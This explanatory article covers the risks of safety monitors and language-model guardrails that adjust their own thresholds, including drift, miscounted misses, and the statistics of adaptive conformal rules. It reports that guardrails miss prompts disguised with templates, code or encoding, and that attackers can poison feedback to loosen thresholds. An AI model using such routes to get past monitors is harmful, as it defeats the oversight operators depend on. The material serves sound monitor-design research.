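# Risks of Safety Monitors That Adjust Their Own Thresholds During Deployment

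## What a self-adjusting safety monitor is and why one is used

A safety monitor scores each item passing through a service, and raises an alarm or blocks the item when the score crosses a set level, called the threshold. The items may be emails, network connections, social media posts or messages to an AI system. A monitor that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is called a guardrail. Some monitors change only when people release a new version, but a self-adjusting monitor changes its own threshold or the way it calculates scores while in use, in response to the traffic and any signals about its mistakes.

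### One monitor at two thresholds

In an example with invented counts, a monitor scores 10,000 messages, 50 of which are harmful. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages more likely to do harm.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful, not flagged (misses) | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 199 | 50 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 9,751 | 9,900 |
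| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| All alarms | 239 | 80 |

A false alarm is a harmless message that the monitor flags, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags, which is 40 of 50 at the lower threshold. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone, which is 9,751 of 9,950 at the same threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the monitor more lenient, and here it prevents 149 false alarms but adds ten misses. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, which the table does not show. It is probably worthwhile if the messages are spam, but probably not if they ask for help with a weapon.

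Harm is rare in this example, so 199 of the 239 alarms are false even at a specificity of 98%. People who review these alarms have a motive to raise the threshold.

For live traffic, an operator has only the last row of this table, the number of alarms (239 or 80). To fill in the other rows, someone must find out which messages were harmful, and any later signal about that (a review, a user report, an appeal, an automatic judgment) is feedback. Feedback is lopsided. Reviewers who check every alarm at the 0.8 threshold will find all 199 false alarms but none of the ten misses. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty at Meta, where the company learns how severe a post is only if a human reviews it. When a monitor moves its threshold, it changes which items reach a reviewer and therefore what its operator can learn next.

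### Four things that can change

The most limited kind of adjustment changes only the threshold, not the scores. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* describes an example from IT operations, an alerting service that continually relearns from past data the level at which a metric such as processor use should trigger an alert.

Other monitors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection*, a defence against floods of requests meant to knock a website offline, stores the peak traffic rates of the past seven days and recalculates them daily. A burst that would have been flagged last week may therefore pass as normal today, even though no one has changed a setting.

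A monitor that scores items with a trained classifier can change the classifier's weights, which are the numbers that turn an item's features into a score. For example, the spam filter documented in Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::AutoLearnThreshold* automatically trains its classifier on the mail it scored highest and lowest.

A monitor can also keep its threshold and weights fixed and use a growing list of rules or past cases. *LiSA* (2026) describes a research system that does this by organising occasional user reports into reusable structure around a fixed guardrail.

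Moving a threshold can fix less than changing the monitor's weights or rules, because it never changes the order of the scores. If a harmful message scores below a thousand harmless ones, no threshold will catch it without also flagging the thousand. New weights or rules can catch it, but they can also change verdicts on messages the monitor used to handle correctly.

### Why operators want adjustment

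A threshold is chosen for particular conditions and can fail when they change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines guardrail probes, which are small classifiers attached to a language model, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1%. After an update to the underlying model, the rate rose in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the example above, false alarms would rise from about 100 to about 1,500. The scores themselves were still good. AUROC, a standard measure of how well scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main comparisons. Choosing a new threshold using harmless prompts, with no new labels, brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

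This example clearly supports adjusting the threshold, since changing that one number fixed the fault. It is weaker support for having the monitor adjust itself, because an operator who updates the underlying model knows when the update happened and can recalibrate by hand.

Traffic can also change form without a release that marks when the change happened. For example, many AI systems attach retrieved documents to a user's question before answering it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such documents, with no attacker involved, flipped the verdicts of input guardrails in 3–24% of cases, depending on the guardrail, and that on average 72% of the flips were for the worse.

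Attackers are another reason to use a monitor that updates. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue for an updating guardrail, starting with a small test of a static one. They write that guardrails such as LlamaGuard report up to 95% accuracy but can fall as low as 12% on unseen attacks. The two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it can be high even for a useless monitor when harm is rare. In the example above, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate. The 12% is a sensitivity, the share of unsafe prompts that were flagged. Yang and colleagues took 100 unsafe prompts in plain language from an existing dataset, disguised each in three ways that the guardrail's training had not covered, and counted how many LlamaGuard-8B flagged. It caught 72% of the plain prompts, 50% of those wrapped in a template of innocent-looking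 instructions, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those in an encoded form.

The like-for-like fall is therefore from 72% to 12%, which is still serious. With 100 prompts in each group, chance could shift a figure by up to about ten points either way, far too little to explain the drop. The test contained no harmless prompts, so it did not measure false alarms.

Larger tests have had similar results. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that publicly available guardrails did worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, and *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrails, still found them vulnerable to encoded prompts. The two tests had conflicting results for Google's ShieldGemma guardrails, which let nearly all harmless prompts through and missed more than half of the harmful ones in Young's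 test, but blocked large amounts of safe content in *TRACE*. Differences in test format may explain part of this, but a guardrail can apparently be too lenient on one stream of prompts and too strict on another.

A moving threshold would have let LlamaGuard catch the disguised prompts only if they still scored above ordinary harmless ones, which Yang and colleagues did not measure in this test. Otherwise the guardrail needs new training data or new rules, which take labour to produce. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the security company Sangfor Technologies, manual hardening against one new threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four threats a month. Ming, Chen and colleagues have since automated most of that cycle.

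Meta has also run a large field test. Avadhanula and colleagues built a system that rescales the scores of many separate risk models every five minutes according to reviewers' verdicts, without retraining the models. Rescaling a model's scores has much the same effect as moving its cut-off. In August 2021 Meta compared this system with its existing one across more than two million review jobs. With the same reviewer capacity, the new system found 13% more harmful content, weighted by severity and expected views, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be trivial. The older system was also a single all-purpose ranker, so some of the improvement may have come from combining many specialised models rather than from adjusting them.

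### The frozen alternative

A frozen monitor's threshold and model change only when people release a new version. Revising it can still be quick. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail for AI agents. Each new version is a configuration change that colleagues review, so the team can change policy without redeploying the infrastructure. The paper reports that the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable requests and allows fewer than 2% of unacceptable ones.

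*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, studies a frozen design that is about as simple as possible. As a language model produces its output, a second model, the verifier, estimates at each step how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ. Unlike in the example above, a low score signals danger, so raising λ makes the monitor stricter. The threshold stays fixed for as long as the monitor runs.

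All the care goes into choosing λ beforehand. The operator collects *n* labelled examples of safe output, drawn from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will handle, and decides on a tolerable false alarm rate ε. For each candidate λ, let R̂(λ) be the share of those examples that would set off an alarm. The rule picks the largest λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon .$$

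The added 1/(*n*+1) counts the next, unseen case as a false alarm. With 199 safe examples and a tolerance ε of 5%, the condition allows at most nine false alarms. The false alarm rate in use then stays within ε on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A more cautious version keeps the rate within ε for all but a small preset fraction of those sets, but detects somewhat less. The same method can cap misses instead of false alarms.

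Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator, which fits a separate statistical model for each step of the output and accumulates evidence through a sequential hypothesis test. On mathematical problems, the cautious fixed threshold caught about as many wrong answers as one form of the e-valuator. The other form caught more at low tolerances, but exceeded its false alarm limit on one of the two language models tested. An e-valuator caught the most on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, while the fixed thresholds caught the most on a dataset of single exchanges. The fixed thresholds raised alarms earlier in every comparison, and did so after about half of the answer on the mathematical problems. Detection also depended a good deal on the verifier. It was nearly complete with a verifier trained on the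 dataset in question, but stayed below 80% with a general-purpose guardrail on the provoked conversations.

The experiments suggest that added complexity helped little while conditions stayed the same. They don't show that frozen monitors are better than self-adjusting ones, because the e-valuators were also frozen. The e-valuators were calibrated on the same examples, and the guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles those examples.

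The effect of keeping a threshold fixed as conditions change varies widely. The fifteenfold rise in false alarms after a model update is a bad case. In a milder one, *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), a study of attack detection in network data, kept both model and threshold fixed through twenty steps of drift, and false alarms rose from 5% to 6.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on another. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of AI decision systems that may decline to decide, calibrated one threshold on ordinary data and another on shifted data. Always using the stricter of the two led to the fewest breaches of an error limit, and matching the threshold to each incoming population added little. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment and want it confirmed on other shifts. Still, it suggests a compromise in which the operator allows for some change when setting the threshold and then keeps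 it fixed.

### Four risks of letting the monitor move

Drift is a change over time in the traffic, or in the relation between scores and harm. Operators use self-adjusting thresholds to cope with drift, but these thresholds can adapt to a harmful change as readily as to a harmless one. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), an announcement about its alerting service, acknowledged that long outages could distort the learned thresholds long afterwards. Microsoft addressed this by detecting such outages and excluding them from the training data. A threshold can also adapt to a change without alerting operators to it. In an experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a self-adjusting threshold kept its error rate close to target during a harmful shift that triggered a separate alarm built to detect such shifts.

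Poisoning means sending data or feedback to a learning monitor to change how it later behaves. An attacker who controls part of the traffic can try to distort a threshold deliberately, as an outage does by accident.

A monitor can slowly lose sensitivity without an attacker or a sudden event. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses monitors that raise their threshold after each alarm and lower it after each item that triggers none, to hold the alarm rate constant. These adjustments also compensate for slow change, whatever its cause, so the alarm rate can stay on target while a fault goes undetected. In the example above, the operator would still count 239 alarms as the number of harmful messages among them fell from 40.

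Loss of auditability means that nobody can establish afterwards which threshold, model or rule produced a given decision. For a frozen monitor, the version number is enough to identify them. A monitor that updates every five minutes can have 288 different states in a day, and a decision can be traced only if those states were saved.

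## How a threshold adjusts itself and what its guarantee covers

The simplest self-adjusting threshold makes one small correction after every item. The operator picks a target rate α, for instance a false alarm rate of 1%, and a step size η, which sets how large the corrections are. If $q_t$ is the threshold when item *t* arrives, the next threshold is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the item caused a false alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α), which makes the monitor more lenient. Any other item lowers it by ηα, which makes the monitor stricter.

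With a target false-alarm rate of α = 1% and a step size of η = 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each item that isn't a false alarm lowers it by 0.0001, so it takes 99 such items to cancel one false alarm. The threshold stops drifting when one item in a hundred is a false alarm.

With the invented counts above, a threshold of 0.8 flags 2% of harmless messages, twice the target, so the rule would raise it. A threshold of 0.9 flags only 0.5%, so the rule would lower it. If the rates change evenly between those two points, the threshold settles near 0.87, and it gets most of the way there from 0.8 within about 2,000 harmless messages. The false alarm rate is then 1%, as the operator asked, but the monitor catches about 33 of the 50 harmful messages, down from 40. The rule doesn't correct for that loss, because $e_t$ is 0 for a miss, just as it is for a harmless message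 that passes.

### From forecasts to alarms

The rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, a forecasting method for data that change over time (Gibbs and Candès, 2021, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*). Ordinary conformal inference puts a range around each forecast that is meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, say 90%. The forecaster makes the range wide enough to have covered 90% of past errors. This works as long as new errors resemble past ones, and fails when they don't, for example after a market crash or a change in the population being forecast.

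Gibbs and Candès added a correction after each outcome. The next range is wider if the true value fell outside the current one, and slightly narrower if it fell inside. Their version adjusts the percentage that determines the width. Later work, including *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), adjusts the cut-off itself, which gives the formula above. For a monitor, a harmless item scoring above the threshold corresponds to the true value falling outside the range. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the method in safety filters for control systems.

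Gibbs and Candès originally tested the adaptive method on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks, and it did well on all of them. They showed results for four on which a fixed method clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election across about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

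But adaptation did not make up for a badly chosen score. When Gibbs and Candès used the raw forecasting error on the stocks instead of the error relative to predicted volatility, coverage varied much more, even with the adaptive rule. In their tests, the rule also received the true answer after every forecast, which few monitors can count on. They left delayed and batched answers as an open problem.

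### The long-run guarantee

The attraction of the rule is a guarantee that needs no assumption about the traffic, which may drift, jump or come from an adversary. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and *B* and the starting threshold does too. Adding up all the corrections over *T* items gives

$$q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha T\right).$$

Dividing by η*T* shows that the average error differs from α by exactly $(q_{T+1}-q_1)/(\eta T)$. The threshold cannot travel far, however. Above *B* no item can trigger an alarm, so the threshold has to come down. Below 0 every harmless item triggers one, so it has to go up. It can overshoot either end by less than one step, and therefore

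$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{B+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

With *B* = 1 and η = 0.01, the margin after 10,000 items is 1.01 percentage points, about as large as the target. The guarantee then ensures only that the monitor raised between 0 and 201 false alarms, when the operator wanted 100. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes 101,000 items.

The actual deviation is usually much smaller, and the operator can calculate exactly what it has been so far from the threshold's current level, as *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) points out for a related rule. If the threshold moved from 0.80 to 0.87 over 10,000 items, the average false alarm rate was 1.07%, whatever the items were. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calls the long-run average "an algebraic property of the update". A false alarm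 rate on target is therefore evidence that the software applied the rule correctly, but not that the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones.

The proof also holds only if every item counts as an error once the threshold is below zero, but a harmful item that the monitor correctly flags is not an error. The rule should therefore skip alarms that reviewers confirm as genuine, and *T* should not count them. Excluding them hardly matters when 50 of 10,000 messages are harmful, but it could matter a great deal during an attack.

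A cap on the threshold removes the guarantee as well. An operator might forbid the threshold to rise above 0.9 so that the monitor never becomes too lenient, but if harmless traffic later scores higher, false alarms can stay above the target rate indefinitely. The guarantee holds only if the threshold can rise until the monitor flags nothing. It also assumes that errors are reported correctly, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows how incorrect reports weaken it.

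### What the average leaves out

Suppose the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1. The rule would move the threshold to about 0.99, where the monitor flags 1% of harmless items and 1% of harmful ones, and the guarantee would fully hold. A monitor that flagged everything 1% of the time and nothing otherwise would also have a 1% false alarm rate and catch 1% of the harm.

Researchers use this kind of useless method to check their own measurements. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that alternates on a fixed schedule between ranges containing everything and ranges containing nothing, so that its coverage exactly matches the target at the end of each cycle. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove that a method of this type can hit the long-run target exactly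 while its error rate at a typical moment is far off. They distinguish between how far the average error rate is from the target and the average size of the gap at each moment. For example, a monitor whose false alarm rate alternates between 0% and 2% meets a 1% target on average, but its rate is always one percentage point off.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that if the data can be anything at all, no informative method can promise to be right about the next item with a given probability. The guarantee is therefore an average over all items instead of a probability for each one, as Principato and Stoltz (2026) describe in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*.

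An average over all items can also hide large differences between groups. If a tenth of the harmless messages are in one language, the monitor could flag 10% of those and none of the others, and still meet a 1% target. Running a separate threshold for each language would help, but each would be based on fewer items. For a group with 1,000 items, the guaranteed margin is 10.1 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful with a 1% target.

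What the guarantee covers also depends on what counts as an error. Kotte studied language models that abstain when a confidence score is low, and counted each abstention as zero error, so a model that answers half its questions and gets 20% of those wrong has an average error of 10%. After a move to a different dataset, the systems missed their target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven step sizes. Under gradual change, however, the rule cut violations from 60% to 4%. The 14 failures may be weaker evidence against the rule than they seem, because Kotte's formula as printed makes the model answer more readily after an error, the reverse of the correction described above.

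For a safety monitor, the most serious gap in a guarantee about false alarms is that it doesn't limit how many harmful inputs the monitor misses. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) discusses detectors that flag inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Developers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, a false alarm rate of 5%. On a standard benchmark, detectors set this way missed between 60% and 96% of the abnormal inputs.

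### Why false alarms are usually the target

An operator would often prefer to hold the miss rate constant, but the rule requires the value of $e_t$ after each item, and reviewers who check only the alarms never find the misses.

Vishwakarma and colleagues show how to control misses instead. (They call a miss a "false positive" because "positive" in their detector means that an input is normal.) Their system begins by sending every input to a human expert. Once it starts letting inputs through, it still sends a small random share *p* of them to the expert, and it counts each miss found this way 1/*p* times to account for misses among the unchecked inputs. The system relaxes its threshold only when a cautious upper estimate of the miss rate is below the target, so the threshold starts out too strict and loosens toward the right setting.

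The resulting guarantee is much stronger than one about a long-run average, because with high probability the miss rate stays below the target at all times after an initial period. But the proof assumes that the traffic does not change, and the system needs many examples of harm before it can relax the threshold at all. The wait grows at least in inverse proportion to the share of harmful items. In the message example, 0.5% of messages are harmful, compared with 20% abnormal inputs in one set of simulations, so the wait would be at least 40 times as long, and people would have to read every message in the meantime. *ASAT* (2025) extends the approach to update the scores as well as the threshold, but it still assumes stable traffic and error-free expert labels.

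The simple update rule can also use random checks. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes a version that divides each step by the probability of getting feedback, which preserves the guarantee on average over the random checks. When checks are rare, this makes the steps very large. If reviewers sample 1% of the traffic and η = 0.01, a single miss moves the threshold by 0.99, almost the whole range of scores. Keeping the steps at their former size means cutting η to 0.0001, and the guarantee then needs about a hundred times as many items to reach the same margin.

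### Speed against stability

Choosing a step size involves a trade-off between the guarantee and the monitor's behaviour. The figures below are for a 1% target and scores between 0 and 1.

| Step size η | Rise after one false alarm | Guaranteed margin after 10,000 items | Items needed for a margin of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 10.0 points | 1,001,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 points | 101,000 |
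| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.11 points | 11,000 |

The largest step has the best guarantee but would make a very poor monitor. One false alarm would raise the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.9, where the monitor in the example catches 60% of harmful messages instead of 80%. Two false alarms in quick succession with the threshold near 0.87 would raise it above 1, and the monitor would then flag nothing for more than 60 items.

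A very small step avoids this but makes the monitor slow to follow a real change. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the gap between actual and target error. Part of the bound comes from lagging behind changes and shrinks as the step grows, while the rest comes from the rule's jitter and grows with the step. The best step is proportional to the square root of the typical change from one item to the next, which an operator does not know in advance. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments because it was fairly stable and still adapted quickly enough.

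With a constant step size, the threshold never settles, even if the traffic is perfectly stable. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, it will keep returning to both extremes, where the monitor flags everything or nothing. At η = 0.01, the monitor in the example would need a surplus of about 14 false alarms in a short time before it stopped flagging, so this might never happen in practice. Smaller fluctuations are a more realistic concern, and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) find in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that these grow with the square root of the step size. By a rough calculation, the threshold in the example would vary by about 0.02 either side of 0.87, enough to change sensitivity by around four percentage points.

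This wandering can look like good performance. In 10,000 harmless items, a threshold fixed at exactly the right level would produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 10 by chance. The self-adjusting threshold, once settled, would produce 100, give or take about 2. Its total varies less because the threshold becomes too lenient after more false alarms than expected and too strict after fewer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same effect in electricity demand data and in a set of images. They compared a constant step of 0.05 with a step that shrank over time. The long-run averages were indistinguishable, and the constant step looked better over windows of 1,000 items. But the underlying coverage, estimated from separate data, was much less stable with the constant step, so an operator who relied on a chart of recent error rates would have picked the less stable option.

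### Shrinking steps and newer rules

If the step shrinks at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the correct value on stable data and still has a long-run guarantee on any data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a margin of $(B+\eta_1)/(\eta_T T)$, where $\eta_1$ is the first step and $\eta_T$ the latest. Their experiments used a step of $t^{-0.6}$, which falls to about 0.004 by the ten-thousandth item. With *B* = 1, the guaranteed margin is then 5 percentage points, about five times as wide as with a constant step of 0.01.

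By the millionth item the step is down to 0.00025, so the threshold barely moves and the monitor would take a long time to respond to a change. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the operator to reset the step to a larger value when the traffic seems to have shifted, and the guarantee still holds if resets are not too frequent. A person or an automatic detector must then decide that a shift has happened, and an automatic detector has a threshold of its own.

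Gui and colleagues have worked out how much a tight guarantee must cost. They consider rules that keep the average error within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target, where a larger β means tighter control. A constant step corresponds to β = 1. They then suppose that the traffic is in fact stable, and add up how far the error rate strays from the target at each moment. For the best possible rule, this total grows in proportion to

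$$T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}.$$

For β up to 1/2, the guarantee adds no extra error, because any rule makes errors of order $\sqrt{T}$ while learning the right threshold from limited data. Beyond 1/2, tighter control of the average makes the monitor less accurate from moment to moment. The count varies by chance, as in the example above of 100 give or take 10, and a rule that must keep it closer to its target than chance allows has to move away from the right threshold. The simple update with shrinking steps does worse than necessary at every β between 0 and 1, and its total error grows as $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$.

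Gui and colleagues also give a rule that achieves the best rate. It sets the threshold from all past scores, as ordinary conformal inference does, and overrides that threshold only when the running count of errors is about to leave the permitted band. In simulations of 250,000 items, this rule stayed closer to the ideal than the step-by-step rule did at all three values of β tested.

For a safety monitor, however, the override is worrying. When one more false alarm would break the limit, the monitor must pass the next item whatever its score, even if that item is harmful. The theory does not penalize this, because it counts only false alarms. An operator could keep the calibration from past scores and drop the override, but would then lose the guarantee for arbitrary data. The optimality result also applies only to stable traffic, and it is still an open question how to stay accurate under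 drift while keeping the guarantee.

Liang and colleagues give up the guarantee for arbitrary data and aim for accuracy at each moment. They assume that items are independent, though the traffic may change suddenly or gradually. Their method holds the threshold fixed for a round, recalibrates it on that round's data, and makes each round three times as long as the last. It starts again with short rounds whenever the error rate over any recent stretch is further from the target than chance would explain. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method based on the same scores can do better in the worst case.

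Like the simple update, this method requires the outcome of every item. But the threshold stays fixed most of the time and changes only after a scheduled recalibration or a detected shift. In practice, this is close to a frozen monitor with a statistical test for when to recalibrate, and it is much easier to review than a threshold that moves after every message.

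## What adjustment corrects and what it hides when traffic changes

A statistical test can detect that traffic has changed, but the right response depends on what changed. Harmless traffic may look different, harm may have become more common, or harm may have taken a form that the monitor scores low. A rule that corrects for false alarms deals only with changes in harmless traffic.

### Three changes that can look alike

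Suppose the example monitor has a threshold of 0.8 and a rule that holds the false alarm rate at 2%. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 messages just after each change, before the threshold has moved.

| | Before | Harmless traffic changes | Harm becomes more common | Harm changes form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 50 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| Harmful, flagged | 40 | 40 | 200 | 16 |
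| Misses | 10 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| False alarms | 199 | 355 | 195 | 199 |
| All alarms | 239 | 395 | 395 | 215 |
| What the rule does | nothing | raises threshold | nothing | nothing |
| Better response | none needed | raise threshold | lower threshold | new weights or rules |

An operator who counts only alarms cannot tell whether harmless messages have started to score higher or harmful messages have become five times as common, because the count rises to 395 either way. If harmful messages change form, the count falls slightly, which looks like a quiet day.

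When harmless traffic changes, perhaps because a news story has people discussing poisons, the rule raises the threshold as intended until the false alarm rate is back at 2%. The monitor loses little sensitivity if scores for harmful traffic have risen too, as seems to have happened with the guardrail probes after a model update, but it can lose a lot if only scores for harmless traffic have risen.

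*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines a prevalence shift as a change in how common harm is while harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. When harm becomes more common, a lower threshold is appropriate. Before the shift, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 catches ten more harmful messages and adds 149 false alarms, about 15 for each extra catch. After the shift, with 250 harmful messages, the same move catches 50 more and adds 146 false alarms, about three for each extra catch. An operator who would accept ten false alarms to catch one more harmful message should therefore prefer 0.9 before the shift and 0.8 after it.

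In general, flagging a message with score *s* is worthwhile when

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}>\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ are how often harmful and harmless messages get that score, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and π is the share of messages that are harmful. When π rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, the last factor falls from 199 to 39, so about a fifth as much evidence is enough to justify an alarm.

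The false alarm rule does not make this correction, because harmless messages still trigger alarms at the same rate. A rule that holds the total number of alarms constant does worse. When harmful messages become five times as common, it would raise the threshold to about 0.88, where the monitor catches 64% of them instead of 80%. Tests on medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) confirm that decision rules tuned on development data don't carry over when the proportion of each class changes. Recalibrating the scores cut the expected cost of errors by an average of 25%.

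An operator can estimate the new share of harm without labels, and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* tests corrections of this kind. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that sensitivity is still 80% and the false alarm rate still 2%, and solves for the number of harmful messages *h*:

$$0.8h+0.02\,(10{,}000-h)=\text{number of alarms}.$$

The correction works only if the operator already knows which kind of change has happened. With 395 alarms, it estimates 250 harmful messages, which is correct if harm has become more common. But it also estimates 250 if harmless traffic has changed and there are still only 50 harmful messages, and the operator would then lower the threshold when they should raise it. If harm has changed form, the 215 alarms give an estimate of 19 harmful messages instead of 50, which suggests raising the threshold.

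When harmful messages change form, moving the threshold helps little because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. In the table, 30 of the 50 harmful messages are now disguised and score below 0.5. A rule that responds only to false alarms would not adjust to catch them. If two days had identical harmless messages, but the harmful messages all scored near 1 on one day and 0 on the other, the threshold would follow practically the same path on both days, because harmful messages never count as errors.

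Statisticians also distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a familiar threat appears in a new language. In concept shift, the relation between an input and its correct verdict changes, as when an innocent word becomes a slur. *WATCH* (2025) describes a system that runs two tests side by side, one on the inputs alone and one that allows for changes in the inputs. The shift is probably benign if only the first test detects a change, but if only the second does, the relation between inputs and verdicts has probably changed.

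### Adapting to a change and reporting it

When traffic changes, moving the threshold can return an error rate to its target, but this doesn't inform anyone that conditions are different. It can also make the change harder to notice, because it removes the errors that would have drawn someone's attention.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* shows how completely a self-adjusting threshold can hide a harmful shift in traffic. A language model scores ten possible answers to each exam question, and the system returns every answer that passes a threshold. A miss occurs when the returned set leaves out the correct answer, and the target miss rate is 10%. When the traffic switched to philosophy questions, the self-adjusting threshold missed 10.7%, compared with 10.1% without the switch. A fixed threshold missed 48.6% with the switch and 12.6% without it, and a separate alarm fired. The size of the self-adjusting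 method's answer sets did not reveal the shift either, at 8.89 answers with the switch and 8.84 without it.

The adjustment corrected the miss rate because this rule learned the correct answer to every question and could respond to misses. But the scores were barely useful for ranking answers to begin with, since choosing 8.84 of the ten answers at random would miss only 11.6% of the time. The example is best read as evidence about reporting. The threshold must have moved a lot to keep the answer sets the same size, so logging it would have shown the change that was not visible in the error rate.

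The separate alarm works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, question after question, that the fixed system misses more often than a certified allowance *b*. With a stake λ, chosen before each question, the gambler's wealth changes by the rule

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\{1+\lambda(M_t-b)\},$$

where $M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With *b* = 17.5% and λ = 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a correct set multiplies it by 0.825. If the true miss rate is within the allowance, the wealth cannot grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The operator can therefore check it after every question without using up the guarantee. (A small additional allowance covers the risk that *b* itself is wrong.)

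In replays of recorded scores, the alarm fired in all 210 runs with a shift that an independent audit had rated harmful, and in none of the 222 benign or unshifted runs. When the researchers altered the scores without changing any misses, the alarm fired 0.3% of the time, while a test for any change in the scores fired up to 96.9% of the time. But the alarm needs the correct answer to every question it uses, and a guardrail rarely gets those answers.

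An alarm can also fail because it monitors the errors of a model that is still adapting. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and weather, in which a small adaptive layer corrects the output of a frozen model. When they introduced a sustained change, the same alarm fired within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none of 45 on the adapted model's errors. Under realistic feedback, the adaptation also made forecasts worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

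When a classifier keeps learning, large changes can be the hardest to detect. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, tested an alarm that adds up errors in excess of the normal rate. On simulated financial data, it detected 913 of 1,080 changes when the classifier was static and none when the classifier kept learning. The alarm's total is roughly the size of the jump in the error rate multiplied by how long the jump lasts, and a classifier that learns quickly cuts large jumps short. In another simulation, the total peaked at about 33 on average when the error rate jumped by 19 to 25 percentage points, but at only 19 when it jumped by 50. With the alarm set to go off at a total of 25, it missed 8% of changes when the jump was about 33 percentage points and 96% when it was 50.

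After the most severe change, the static classifier was right about 74.5% of the time, while the learning one recovered to 98.5%. Detection also depends on the type of alarm, and one that compares error rates between two recent stretches of traffic detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with a learning classifier. A simple way to get both adaptation and a usable signal is to let the monitor adapt and attach the alarm to a frozen copy that scores the same traffic without acting on it.

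Guarantees on alarms also depend on assumptions. In Han and colleagues' forecasts, successive 96-step targets shared 95 of their 96 values, which broke the assumption behind the first alarm they tried. In a simulation with no change, this overlap increased the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three in 60 to 58 or 59. A moderation alarm could have a similar problem, because messages from one conversation or spam campaign are also closely related.

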